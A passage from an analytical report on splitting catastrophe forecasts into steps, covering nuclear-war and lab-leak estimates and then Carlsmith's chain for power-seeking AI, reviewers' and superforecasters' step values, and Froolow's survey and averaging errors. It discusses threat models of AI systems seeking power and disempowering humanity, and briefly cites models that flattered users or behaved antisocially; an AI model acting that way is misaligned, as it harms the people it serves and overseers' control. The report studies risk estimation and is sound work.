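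Accident records can still put an upper limit on the risk, because a laboratory can't start a pandemic this way without first infecting a worker. For influenza, though, that limit is high. At 0.2% a year for each laboratory, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection. Most people would want the chance of a pandemic to be far lower than that, so they still have to argue about the second step.

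They may not need to settle how large the risk is to make a decision. *Gain-of-Function Research* explains that Lipsitch and his co-authors want to compare these experiments with safer ones that could answer the same scientific questions. If a safer experiment would teach us as much, it is the better choice whether the risk of a pandemic is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The disagreement is then about the benefits of the research, which accident records can't help settle.

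### Hellman's estimate of nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, published *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* in 2008. He had looked for earlier estimates of how often to expect deterrence to fail and found none. To keep the problem manageable, he considered only one route to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba. He later set out the calculation for students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

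| Step | Basis | Value | Product so far, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a crisis over Cuba | Three cases in 50 years | 6% a year | 6% |
| It causes a major crisis | One of the three cases | 1/3 | 2% |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | Judgement | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | Judgement | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

His three cases were the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His final range implies that the risk of full-scale war over a 78-year lifetime is between 1.5% and about one in three. He regarded this as a lower bound because it includes only crises about Cuba.

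The table's two data-based steps contain only one useful observation between them. The first step is 3/50 and the second is 1/3, so the threes cancel and leave 1/50. If Hellman had found six potential causes instead of three, the first step would have been 12%, the second 1/6, and the result still 2%. The estimate depends on the occurrence of one major crisis in 50 years. In a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman merges the two steps into a single rate of major crises, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

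One event is not much to base a rate on. If crises occur at random at a steady rate, one crisis in 50 years gives a 90% interval of 0.1% to 9.5% a year. The upper limit is more than 90 times the lower, while Hellman's range for each judged step spans only a factor of five.

On his own numbers, the data-based part of the estimate is less certain than the judged part. The crisis rate contributes about 68% of the log variance if his judged ranges are evenly spread on a log scale and the crisis rate has the usual distribution for someone who starts with no information. Taken at face value, the table gives the opposite impression, that the uncertainty comes from the last two rows.

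However, Hellman's ranges for those rows may well be too narrow, because people who took part in the 1962 crisis disagreed widely about how dangerous it had been. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, thought there had been no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

Hellman had good reason to discount the two optimists, who didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. But including Bundy's 1% would have lowered the bottom of the final range from 0.02% to 0.002% a year. The range for the use of a nuclear weapon would then have been 1% to 50%, and that step would have contributed about 53% of the log variance, compared with 39% for the crisis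 rate. Historians' discoveries about the Soviet weapons therefore affected the estimate more than the count of crises did, even though those discoveries can't be turned into a frequency.

Hellman sometimes presents a judgement as a frequency. In the later chapter, he suggests a chance of around 25% that one of the submarines would have fired its torpedo, since one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to. He also discusses Pristina airport in Kosovo, where in 1999 a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Since one of the two generals was willing to take that risk, Hellman's first rough estimate is a 50% chance that the British general might have been willing too. These guesses may be sensible, but a sample of two people chosen because they disagreed can hardly give any answer except a half.

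By 2020 Hellman had changed his approach. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, he prefers to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war directly, to the nearest power of ten. He argues that 10% a year is too high, because the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would then be less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean we could go on as we are for about a thousand years before a war. That leaves 1%, meaning roughly 0.3% to 3%.

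The upper limit is the best use of data in any of Hellman's estimates. It requires only the fact that there has been no nuclear war and the assumption that the risk is roughly constant, so it does not depend on a list of crises or an opinion about how they escalate. His lower limit still depends on the judgment he had hoped to avoid, which is how likely a crisis is to end in nuclear war. In the later chapter, he defends this limit by saying that there would be about 15 major crises in a thousand years, at least one of which would probably end in nuclear war. He is right if each crisis has a 10% chance of doing so, because the probability of at least one war is then 79%. At Bundy's 1%, it is only 14%.

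The middle of Hellman's 2008 range, on a log scale, is 0.1% a year, so his central estimate rose by a factor of ten. In 2008 he had deliberately chosen cautious values to avoid seeming alarmist, and had counted only the Cuban Missile Crisis. He later stopped doing both, and hardly any of the increase came from new data on how often crises occur. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the earlier risk to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the new risk to playing it once a year. That fifteenfold increase is his judgement of how dangerous the war was.

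The record of crises is useful even without the final number, because it can show where to reduce the risk. Hellman compares it to the record of the supersonic airliner Concorde before July 2000, when its first fatal crash occurred after a piece of a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had already failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of ordinary airliners' tyres, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could see that they ought to do something about the tyres without knowing the chance of a fire.

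For the same reason, Hellman suggests that analysts might study only the rate of major crises, instead of the whole chain. Halving that rate would halve the risk of war by this route, as long as the remaining crises were no more dangerous than before. This approach would also answer the objection to assigning probabilities to events that have never happened, because a major crisis has happened once.

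## How much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe lies in the step with data

People who argue about the risk of an AI catastrophe usually compare totals, but totals such as 1% and 50% don't show where they disagree. Carlsmith's reviewers gave their own values for each of his six steps, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* links to a public table of their answers. We can use that table to calculate how far apart the reviewers would still be if they all agreed about timelines, the step with the best data.

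The reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers and a software engineer on an AI research team. The table below shows, in percentages, the values from Carlsmith and from every reviewer who gave all six. The last two columns are calculated from those values.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Product if timelines were 100% |
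|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 57 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 46 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 11 | 15 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9.0 | 14 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
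| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 1.35 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |

The first calculations leave out David Thorstad because two of his values are so low that they would determine most of the results on their own. The other nine products range from 0.4% to 44%, so the largest is about 107 times the smallest.

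Suppose that trends in AI capability had settled the timelines step, and all nine people put it at 100%. Their products would run from 1.35% to 57%, still a factor of 42. The factor would be the same for any other value they all used. Most of the change is at the low end, where Aschenbrenner's estimate quadruples because he had given timelines only 25%. Kokotajlo's rises by a factor of 1.3. If the nine also agreed about incentives, which has some data too, the factor would fall only to 37.

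### Dividing the spread among the steps

The highest and lowest products depend on two people, while the variance of the logarithms uses all nine and can be divided exactly among the steps.

Take one reviewer. Let d₁ be the distance between the log of her timelines value and the group's average log for that step, and define d₂ to d₆ in the same way for the other steps. Let D be the distance between the log of her product and the group's average. Because logs add,

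D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆.

Multiplying both sides by D and averaging over the nine people gives

average of D² = average of d₁D + average of d₂D + … + average of d₆D.

The left side is the variance of the log products, and each term on the right is one step's contribution. Dividing a term by the variance gives that step's share of the disagreement between people. The shares calculated earlier for Carlsmith's chain were shares of one forecaster's uncertainty.

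Garfinkel's product, for example, is about a twelfth of the group's typical value. On the log scale, half of the gap comes from his 15% for alignment difficulty and about a quarter from his 30% for timelines. The table shows the result for the whole group.

| Step | Lowest and highest value | Share of the spread | Factor between highest and lowest product if all nine agreed on this step |
|---|---|---|---|
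| Timelines | 25% to 90% | 20% | 42 |
| Incentives | 50% to 90% | 2% | 96 |
| Alignment difficulty | 15% to 80% | 25% | 45 |
| High-impact failures | 10% to 90% | 17% | 60 |
| Disempowerment | 20% to 95% | 25% | 34 |
| Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 11% | 82 |

No single step dominates the spread. The timelines step accounts for about a fifth of it, slightly more than the sixth it would account for if all six steps contributed equally.

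Variation in the timelines values alone accounts for only 7% of the variance. The other 13 points of that fifth arise because reviewers who gave low values to timelines, such as Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel, tended to give low values to later steps too. (The correlation between the log of timelines and the log of the product of the other five steps is 0.6.) These 13 points are half of the variance due to this overlap, and the method assigns the other half to the later steps.

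If all nine people adopted the same timelines value and changed nothing else, the whole overlap would disappear, and the variance would fall by 34% instead of 20%. But some of them might also revise their estimates for the later steps.

With only nine reviewers, leaving one out can change these shares a good deal. Without Garfinkel, the share for alignment difficulty falls from 25% to about 12%. Without the anonymous engineer, who gave high-impact failures a probability of only 10%, that step's share falls from 17% to 11%. The share for timelines is steadier, staying between 15% and 23% no matter which reviewer is left out.

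There are other reasons to be cautious about the reviews. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and one academic economist who wrote a review declined to publish it. The reviews also come from different times, since Carlsmith added Lifland's in 2022 and Levinstein's in 2023. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, described some of the claims as imprecise and asked for only "a loose sense" of what reviewers thought. Every reviewer could also see Carlsmith's own numbers, and Aschenbrenner gave the same values on three of the six steps. People who made their estimates without seeing those numbers might disagree more.

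### People for whom timelines matter a lot or not at all

Thorstad wanted a stronger argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and he doubted that any loss of human control would be permanent. He gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment, so the product of his estimates is about 1 in 4.5 million. If he is included, the products differ by a factor of almost two million. Those two steps then account for 83% of the spread, and the timelines step accounts for less than 1%.

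He also put the timelines step at 75%, higher than Carlsmith did. Even certainty that APS systems were coming would therefore raise his estimate by only a third, to about 1 in 3.4 million. Leaving him out makes the step with data seem to explain more of the disagreement, and including him lets one person determine the result, but timelines is not the main source of disagreement in either case.

The result is very different for the philosopher David Wallace, who isn't in the table because he gave no value for catastrophe. He put timelines at only 10%. His five values multiply to 1.7%, but would multiply to 17% if timelines were certain. Most of his apparent optimism came from his forecast about AI progress, a kind of belief that trend data can change.

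Timelines also matter to one of the most pessimistic reviewers. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares merged the six steps into three and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He wrote that most of the remaining chance of survival came from the possibility that we have more time than he expects. If the first step were certain, his product would rise to 90%, a small relative increase, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe by this route would fall from 23% to 10%. The first step, which is the one with data, therefore accounts for more than half of that 23%.

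### What the superforecasters disagreed about

In 2022 Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a second set of reviews. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, gave values for the same six steps. They first worked alone, then could discuss the questions and challenge each other on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in. The table compares their final medians, from May 2023, with Carlsmith's original values.

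| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 1.2 times higher |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 times higher |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 1.5 times higher |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 times lower |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 times lower |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 times lower |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 times lower |

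The superforecasters' medians for the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. If Carlsmith had adopted their 80% for timelines, his product for all six steps would have been 30 times theirs instead of 25 times.

The values that the superforecasters first gave on their own show the same pattern. The log method can't use two of the 21 sets of answers, because one gives disempowerment a probability of zero, which has no logarithm, and another leaves a step blank. Among the other 19 superforecasters, the last three steps account for nearly all of the spread, and the timelines step accounts for less than 1%. Some of the 19 gave extremely low values to later steps, but the timelines share stays below 1% even without the two people whose six values have the lowest products.

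Among the superforecasters, agreement about timelines would have made the variance about 3% larger. Those who doubted that powerful systems would arrive by 2070 tended to give somewhat higher probabilities to the remaining steps. One gave 9% to timelines and 50% to disempowerment, while another gave 80% and 0.1%. Reviewers who doubted one step mostly doubted the others too, whereas some of the superforecasters' doubts about one step were offset by higher estimates on others. Shared data on one step therefore doesn't necessarily bring people's final estimates closer together.

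The study also shows how much a forecaster's answer on timelines can depend on what she thinks the measurements are evidence for. The same group that gave 80% to APS systems by 2070 gave 40% to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by that year. The two thresholds have different definitions, so both answers can be right, but Carlsmith wondered whether the difference in wording justified such a large gap. The two answers differ by a factor of two, while Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed by a factor of only 1.2 on the original timelines question.

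Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' total, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. He was especially reluctant to defer to their 40% for catastrophe, since he regards that step as largely a matter of ethics. That reluctance is reasonable, but the catastrophe step explains only a factor of 2.4. Most of the gap comes from the steps for high-impact failures and disempowerment, which are predictions about what will happen.

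*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that tried to find the source of such disagreements directly. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The organisers looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a participant's mind. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux. The project predates most of the measurements that forecasters now use for timelines, but this finding fits the step values from the same spring, when the superforecasters already expected powerful systems and still thought catastrophe very unlikely.

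A later survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives a possible reason. According to the summary in *The Economics of p(doom)*, it found that experts fall into two camps, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent they can't. In Carlsmith's chain, that difference would mainly affect the estimates for alignment difficulty and the steps after it. Two people from opposite camps could use the same capability trend to agree on when AI will reach human level, yet reach opposite conclusions about the danger.

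### Totals that differ from the product

All of this assumes that people's estimates of the total risk match the product of their estimates for each step, and some people's don't. The superforecasters' median estimates for the steps multiply to 0.2%, but the median of the totals they stated was 1%, five times as high.

Part of such a gap can come from multiplying medians. Suppose one forecaster gives two steps 90% and 10%, another gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives 50% to both. The median for each step is 50%, and these medians multiply to 25%, but the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. The median for each step can come from a different person, so the medians together may not match anyone's view. In the superforecasters' first round, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, while the median total estimate was 0.3%.

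Some forecasters also gave totals far from the product of their own steps. One superforecaster's steps multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the stated total was 15%. Each total is exactly the number that forecaster gave for disempowerment. They may have answered that step with an overall probability instead of a conditional one, the same mistake the commuter made with her 20% and 50%. If so, the table mislabels their later values.

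Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%. Even certainty about timelines would raise his product only to 57%, so no measurement of AI progress could close the gap. Soares thought his 77% was a bit too low, partly because he also gave some probability to catastrophes that don't meet all three of his conditions. Lifland's stated total matches his product at 30%, but he gave 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. He also complains in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's way of splitting up the risk may push everyone's estimates down. People who think long chains do this have a reason to set their total above the product, whether or not they are right.

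When stated totals replace the products of the step probabilities, the nine estimates range from 0.4% to 65%, a factor of about 160. The shares in the earlier table don't apply to these totals, because Kokotajlo's total is 21 points higher than his product and nobody can tell how much of that difference he would attribute to each step.

### More recent chains

Newer estimates have tended to start from a high value for the arrival of powerful AI. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog gave one in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares which argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone. He gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds such AI, and a 70% chance that ordinary training makes it safe enough. If that fails, he gave 70% to better alignment methods. If those fail too, there was a 60% chance that people notice the danger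 and shut the systems down, and finally a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity. The probability that everything goes wrong is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%.

If powerful AI were certain, the estimate would rise to only 2.9%. But it would rise to 23% for a reader who gave each of the two alignment steps a 90% chance of failure instead of 30%.

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* replies from a much more pessimistic position. It restates the five steps in wording the blogger accepted, then disputes nearly all of them. The argument about alignment is particularly relevant here because both sides cite the behaviour of existing AI systems. The blogger considers these systems mostly friendly and takes this as a sign that training works. The reply cites models that flattered their users or behaved antisocially, and argues that even the better-behaved ones only look safe because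 they are too weak to do serious harm.

More records of good behaviour would not settle this, because the pessimist also expects weak systems to behave well. Measured trends would not settle the step about building powerful AI either. The blogger told his critic that his 90% covered any time until the very distant future, so a trend that shifted the arrival date by ten years would hardly change it.

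*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive the next few thousand years. AI might hit a scientific barrier, humanity might ban the dangerous research, powerful systems might have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The risk is the product of the probabilities that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The evidence from trends bears mainly on the scientific barrier. Cappelen and colleagues cite scaling laws, measured relationships between the computing power used to train a model and its accuracy, as a reason to doubt that such a barrier will save us.

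Leonard Dung objects that Cappelen and colleagues' list of ways to survive may be incomplete. For example, there might be many powerful AI systems, each kept from taking control by the others. He argues that multiplying the probabilities that each listed way fails therefore tends to give too high an estimate of the risk, whereas an estimate like Carlsmith's tends to be too low because it may leave out routes to disaster. He suggests using the first as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound. If someone's lower bound came out above their upper bound, at least one of the two would have to be wrong. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept the objection in principle but doubt that they have missed much.

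Both bounds rest on opinion, unlike the ceiling on asteroid risk. Dung's proposed check is still useful because it can expose a contradiction in one forecaster's views without any data about catastrophes.

Other recent work helps less in locating the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses its own rough guesses for the factor values, loosely based on the experts' public statements. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates existential outcomes that follow a large AI catastrophe from those that occur without one, such as a gradual loss of human control. It warns that multiplying general factors such as capability and autonomy would hide important differences between these routes, and treats its own formula as an accounting identity, not a risk estimate.

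The survival approach makes it easy to calculate how data on the first step would change what an optimist has to believe about the others. Suppose she wants to keep her risk estimate below 1% and thinks all four ways of surviving are equally reliable. Each must then work at least 68% of the time when the earlier ones have failed, because the chance of all four failing is then 0.316⁴, or about 1%. If trend data convinced her that no scientific barrier would stop AI, the other three would each have to work about 78% of the time. She might decide this was too much to expect and raise her estimate, or she might become more confident in bans, alignment and oversight.

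## Whether a wide spread in one step changes the final probability

An AI catastrophe will happen once or not at all, so nobody will ever observe a rate. That makes it unclear what a forecaster means when she says the risk is about 5% but could be anywhere from 1% to 12%. If the steps based on opinion have wide ranges, she also needs to know whether the width of those ranges should change the 5%.

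Suppose the commuter has to make a single journey on an unfamiliar line. On half of such lines people miss their connection 1% of the time, and on the other half 49% of the time. She doesn't know which kind hers is. Her probability of missing the connection is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 49% = 25%.

This is the arithmetic mean of the possible values, each weighted by how likely it is. An insurer offers her £5 if she misses the connection, for a premium of £1, which is a good deal if the probability of missing it is above 20%. If 200 people in her position bought the policy, half of them on each kind of line, 50 would miss their connection and the insurer would pay out £250 for £200 in premiums. She and a friend whose line has a known rate of exactly 25% should both buy it. The commuter's range is much wider than her friend's, but they have the same probability and should accept the same bets.

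The same holds for a chain of steps. As in the proof of Goodman's formula, when the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, however wide the spread in each step. If Carlsmith's disempowerment step were equally likely to be 5% or 75%, instead of exactly 40%, his product would be either 0.6% or 9.6%, which still averages 5.1%.

### Froolow's survey

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Froolow (2022) argued that the width of the spread in each step greatly affects the final probability. Froolow, who works in health economics, wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund put the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI at 15% if somebody builds AGI, and gave 3% as an example of a figure that would change its direction. Froolow's headline figure was 1.6%.

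He adapted Carlsmith's chain to the contest's question. He removed the step on timelines, because the question assumed AGI, and added a step for nobody deliberately telling the AGI to do something catastrophic. He then surveyed people in online communities interested in AI risk. Of the 42 who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the steps before it | All respondents | Experts |
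|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Alignment is hard | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately uses the AGI for catastrophe | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the chance to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
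| Average of the totals people stated | 23.2% | 39.1% |

After getting 18.7%, Froolow used the sampling method from the work on the Drake equation. In each of 5,000 runs, a computer picked one person's answer for each step at random and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of the runs gave a probability below 3%, and around 5% gave 50% or higher. He concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world and that people who worry about AI have systematically overestimated the danger.

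His explanation is that low values in a chain reduce the product more than high values can offset. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves the product unchanged. This does make most runs low. The skew disappeared when he varied Carlsmith's own values by at most 1%, so it comes from the width of the answers. It remained when he used only the experts' answers, or adjusted values from Carlsmith and his reviewers, with 35% to 40% of the runs below 3%.

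He then compared the runs below 3% with the runs above 35% to see which steps separated them. The answers on incentives looked much the same in both groups, though with an average of 97% they had little room to vary. Alignment difficulty did separate the groups, since many low-risk runs had a value of 20% or less for it and almost no high-risk runs did. The most informative steps were deliberate misuse, with a dividing line at about 60%, and disempowerment, with one at about 50%. He set misuse aside because an AI that somebody uses to kill people is still a disaster, even though the AI isn't out of control. That left disempowerment, the step on which the experts also differed most from everyone else.

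### Where the 1.6% comes from

Readers of the essay objected that he had taken the wrong average. In his own results, the 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the total probability, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 runs was 9.65%. When he later multiplied the arithmetic means of the six steps, without any sampling, he got 9.74%. The two figures should agree apart from sampling noise and some missing answers, so the sampling had no real effect on the probability to bet on.

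The rest of the gap comes from how Froolow averaged the answers. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Froolow took the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converted the result back into a probability. This method gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100% than the arithmetic mean does. For example, it gives 91% for 50% and 99% (the arithmetic mean is 74.5%), and 9% for 50% and 1% (the arithmetic mean is 25.5%).

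He used this average twice, with opposite effects. Most answers for the individual steps were high, so it raised the step averages, and their product came to 18.7% instead of 9.7%. Most of the final products were low, so it reduced their average from 9.65% to 1.6%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is therefore mostly the result of using an average that inflated the first figure and deflated the second. A commuter who averaged her 1% and 49% this way would get 9% and turn down insurance that was worth buying.

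The method suits the Fermi paradox better than it suits AI risk. Sandberg and colleagues used invented galaxies to show that the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance that there are none. For AI, the forecaster is averaging the probability of the event she wants to know about. If a coin flip decides between a 3% risk and a 33% risk, the overall risk is 18%, the same as if both outcomes carried an 18% risk.

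### His replies

Froolow answered that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that arguing over averages missed his point, which was about the distribution. For example, people have slightly fewer than two legs on average, but trousers made to fit that average wouldn't sell. He also noted that the contest didn't require entrants to share the fund's idea of probability.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice when several forecasters of similar skill have each estimated the same event. It treats 99.99% as a much more confident answer than 99%, while the arithmetic mean hardly distinguishes them. But in that case it would be natural to average the totals that people stated, which gives 23.2%. The 1.6% comes from artificial sets of answers, most of which match no single respondent's, and he acknowledged that almost every respondent had put the overall risk higher than that.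 If the runs are instead possible worlds, as he usually describes them, the arithmetic mean is correct.

The claim that we *probably* live in a low-risk world is also weaker than it sounds, because any probability can be split into a spread in many ways. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, or an even chance of 1% or 19%. It could also be a 90% chance of a world where catastrophe never happens and a 10% chance of one where it does, which is how somebody looking back from the far future would split it. On that view, we probably live in a zero-risk world whenever the risk is below 50%. A spread is meaningful only when the forecaster specifies what evidence would show which value is right, and a survey of opinions doesn't include that information.

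The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a few low answers. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow reran the simulation without the lowest 10% of the estimates for each step (he may have removed the highest as well), and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He accepted that he had overlooked this important limitation.

A different choice of average can also make a wide step *raise* the estimate. Say a forecaster gives a step a middle value of 1%, but thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be right. The arithmetic mean of the three is 3.7%. Two independent steps like this multiply to 0.14%, about 14 times the 0.01% she gets from the middle values. So anyone who fills in a chain has to know whether the 1% is her middle value or already her probability, because in the second case the width has no further effect.

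### Steps that are wrong together

All of this assumes that errors in different steps are independent. Froolow himself warned that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". For example, if the first AGI is a copy of a human brain, alignment might be easy because the system would already have human values. A high answer on one step should then be paired with a low answer on another, but picking each answer at random ignores that link.

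For two steps with means m₁ and m₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and a correlation ρ between their errors, the average product is

m₁m₂ + ρσ₁σ₂.

A wide spread in one step changes the average final probability only if another step is also uncertain and the errors in the two are correlated. Suppose two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If their errors are independent, the average product is 25%. If the steps are always high together or low together, it is the average of 4% and 64%, or 34%. If one is high whenever the other is low, it is 16%. But if one step is known to be exactly 50%, the average is 25% however widely the other is spread around 50%.

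A forecaster who measures one step should also revise her estimate of any step that tends to be high or low with it. Suppose two steps are equally likely to be both 20% or both 80%. The total is then either 4% or 64%, so her estimate before measuring should be the average, 34%. If she measures the first step and corrects the second to match, she will end up at 4% or 64%. If she leaves the second at 50%, she will end up at 10% or 40%, which is wrong either way and averages only 25%. Good data on one step can therefore make the total too low on average if she doesn't revise the opinion steps.

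The correlations in Froolow's survey were modest, and he thought his results would hold despite them. He checked by multiplying each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different people. The table shows his results and the same calculation for Carlsmith and the eight reviewers in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* who gave all six values, excluding Thorstad. The figures for these nine people were calculated for this report from their published values.

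| Group and average | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Survey, arithmetic mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |
| Carlsmith and reviewers, geometric mean | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Carlsmith and reviewers, arithmetic mean | 7.5% | 11.8% |

Froolow considered the difference between 1.6% and 2.3% tolerable because everyone's uncertainty spans at least a factor of ten. But the arithmetic mean nearly doubles, from below the Future Fund's 15% to slightly above it. The same 42 people's answers can therefore support either a number much lower than the fund's or one slightly higher.

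For the nine Carlsmith raters, the geometric mean of the probabilities (not odds) is 4.7% whether it is taken for each step and then multiplied, or taken over the raters' final probabilities. The two match because the average of a sum of logs is the sum of their averages, whatever the correlation between steps. With ordinary averages, multiplying the six step averages gives 7.5%, but averaging the raters' final probabilities gives 11.8%, because raters who gave a high value to one step tended to give high values to others.

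Whether to use 7.5% or 11.8% depends on why the raters' answers are correlated across steps. AI development may really be either manageable at most stages or dangerous at most stages, with the raters disagreeing about which. A forecaster who thinks so, and finds all nine views equally plausible, should use 11.8%. Alternatively, some raters may just be more pessimistic than others and answer every question accordingly. In that case, the forecaster might treat their answers as separate evidence about each step and prefer something nearer 7.5%. The numbers alone don't show which explanation is right.

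Both averages depend on who is included. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's estimates make up 70% of the total behind the arithmetic mean of 11.8%, which falls to 4.6% without them. Adding Thorstad's tiny product lowers the arithmetic mean only to 10.6% but cuts the geometric mean from 4.7% to 1.4%. Giving each person equal weight is also a judgement, and here it affects the result about as much as any of the steps.

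The timelines step contributes fairly little to the correlation effect. If all nine adopted the group's average for timelines, 61%, and changed nothing else, the arithmetic mean would fall from 11.8% to 10.3%. Doing the same for disempowerment would lower it to 9.4%. Since the step's average stays the same in each case, these drops come only from removing the link between that step and the others.

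### What the width is useful for

Even when a wide spread in an opinion-based step doesn't change the final probability, it affects how soon that estimate is likely to change and how valuable further research is. Froolow was right that a single number doesn't show this. In the discussion of his essay, he described a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that one bad electrician wired some of the houses in the area. Those houses have a 50% chance, and the others have 1%.

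For the average risk to be 10%, the bad electrician must have wired about 18% of the houses. Suppose a fire costs £100,000, and rewiring costs £12,000 and cuts the risk to 1%. Over the next year, an owner who doesn't know who wired her house would avoid £9,000 of fire losses on average by rewiring, which is less than the rewiring costs. If she learns that the bad electrician wired it, rewiring would avoid £49,000 of losses on average, or £37,000 after paying for the work. She has an 18% chance of learning this, so finding out who wired the house is worth about £6,800 to her. If every house had a 10% risk, finding out would be worth nothing, though a fair insurance premium would be the same.

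Froolow recommends that funders spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, prepare a separate strategy for each, and move resources from questions such as when AI will arrive to questions about alignment and containment. His results give some support to studying containment, but they can't show that timelines deserve less attention, because his survey assumed that AGI would be built and so left out the timelines step. The step still matters, because it accounted for about a fifth of the disagreement among the nine Carlsmith raters.

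Research is also worth funding only if it can find the answer and the answer would change what somebody does. The owner can look up who wired her house. For disempowerment, a funder can't tell from a wide range of opinions what the forecasters are unsure about. It might be a fixed fact, such as whether people can contain a system much more capable than themselves, which a funder would want to investigate. Or it might be something people can still change, such as whether only a few careful companies will be able to build one, which a funder would want to influence. Froolow asked his respondents for a single percentage at each step, and the same 57% could come from either kind of doubt.

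## Whether splitting a forecast into steps makes it more accurate

A forecaster could guess the risk of an AI catastrophe directly instead of multiplying six probabilities. Researchers can't compare the two methods on AI catastrophe, but they have compared them on questions with known answers.

### Experiments with quantities

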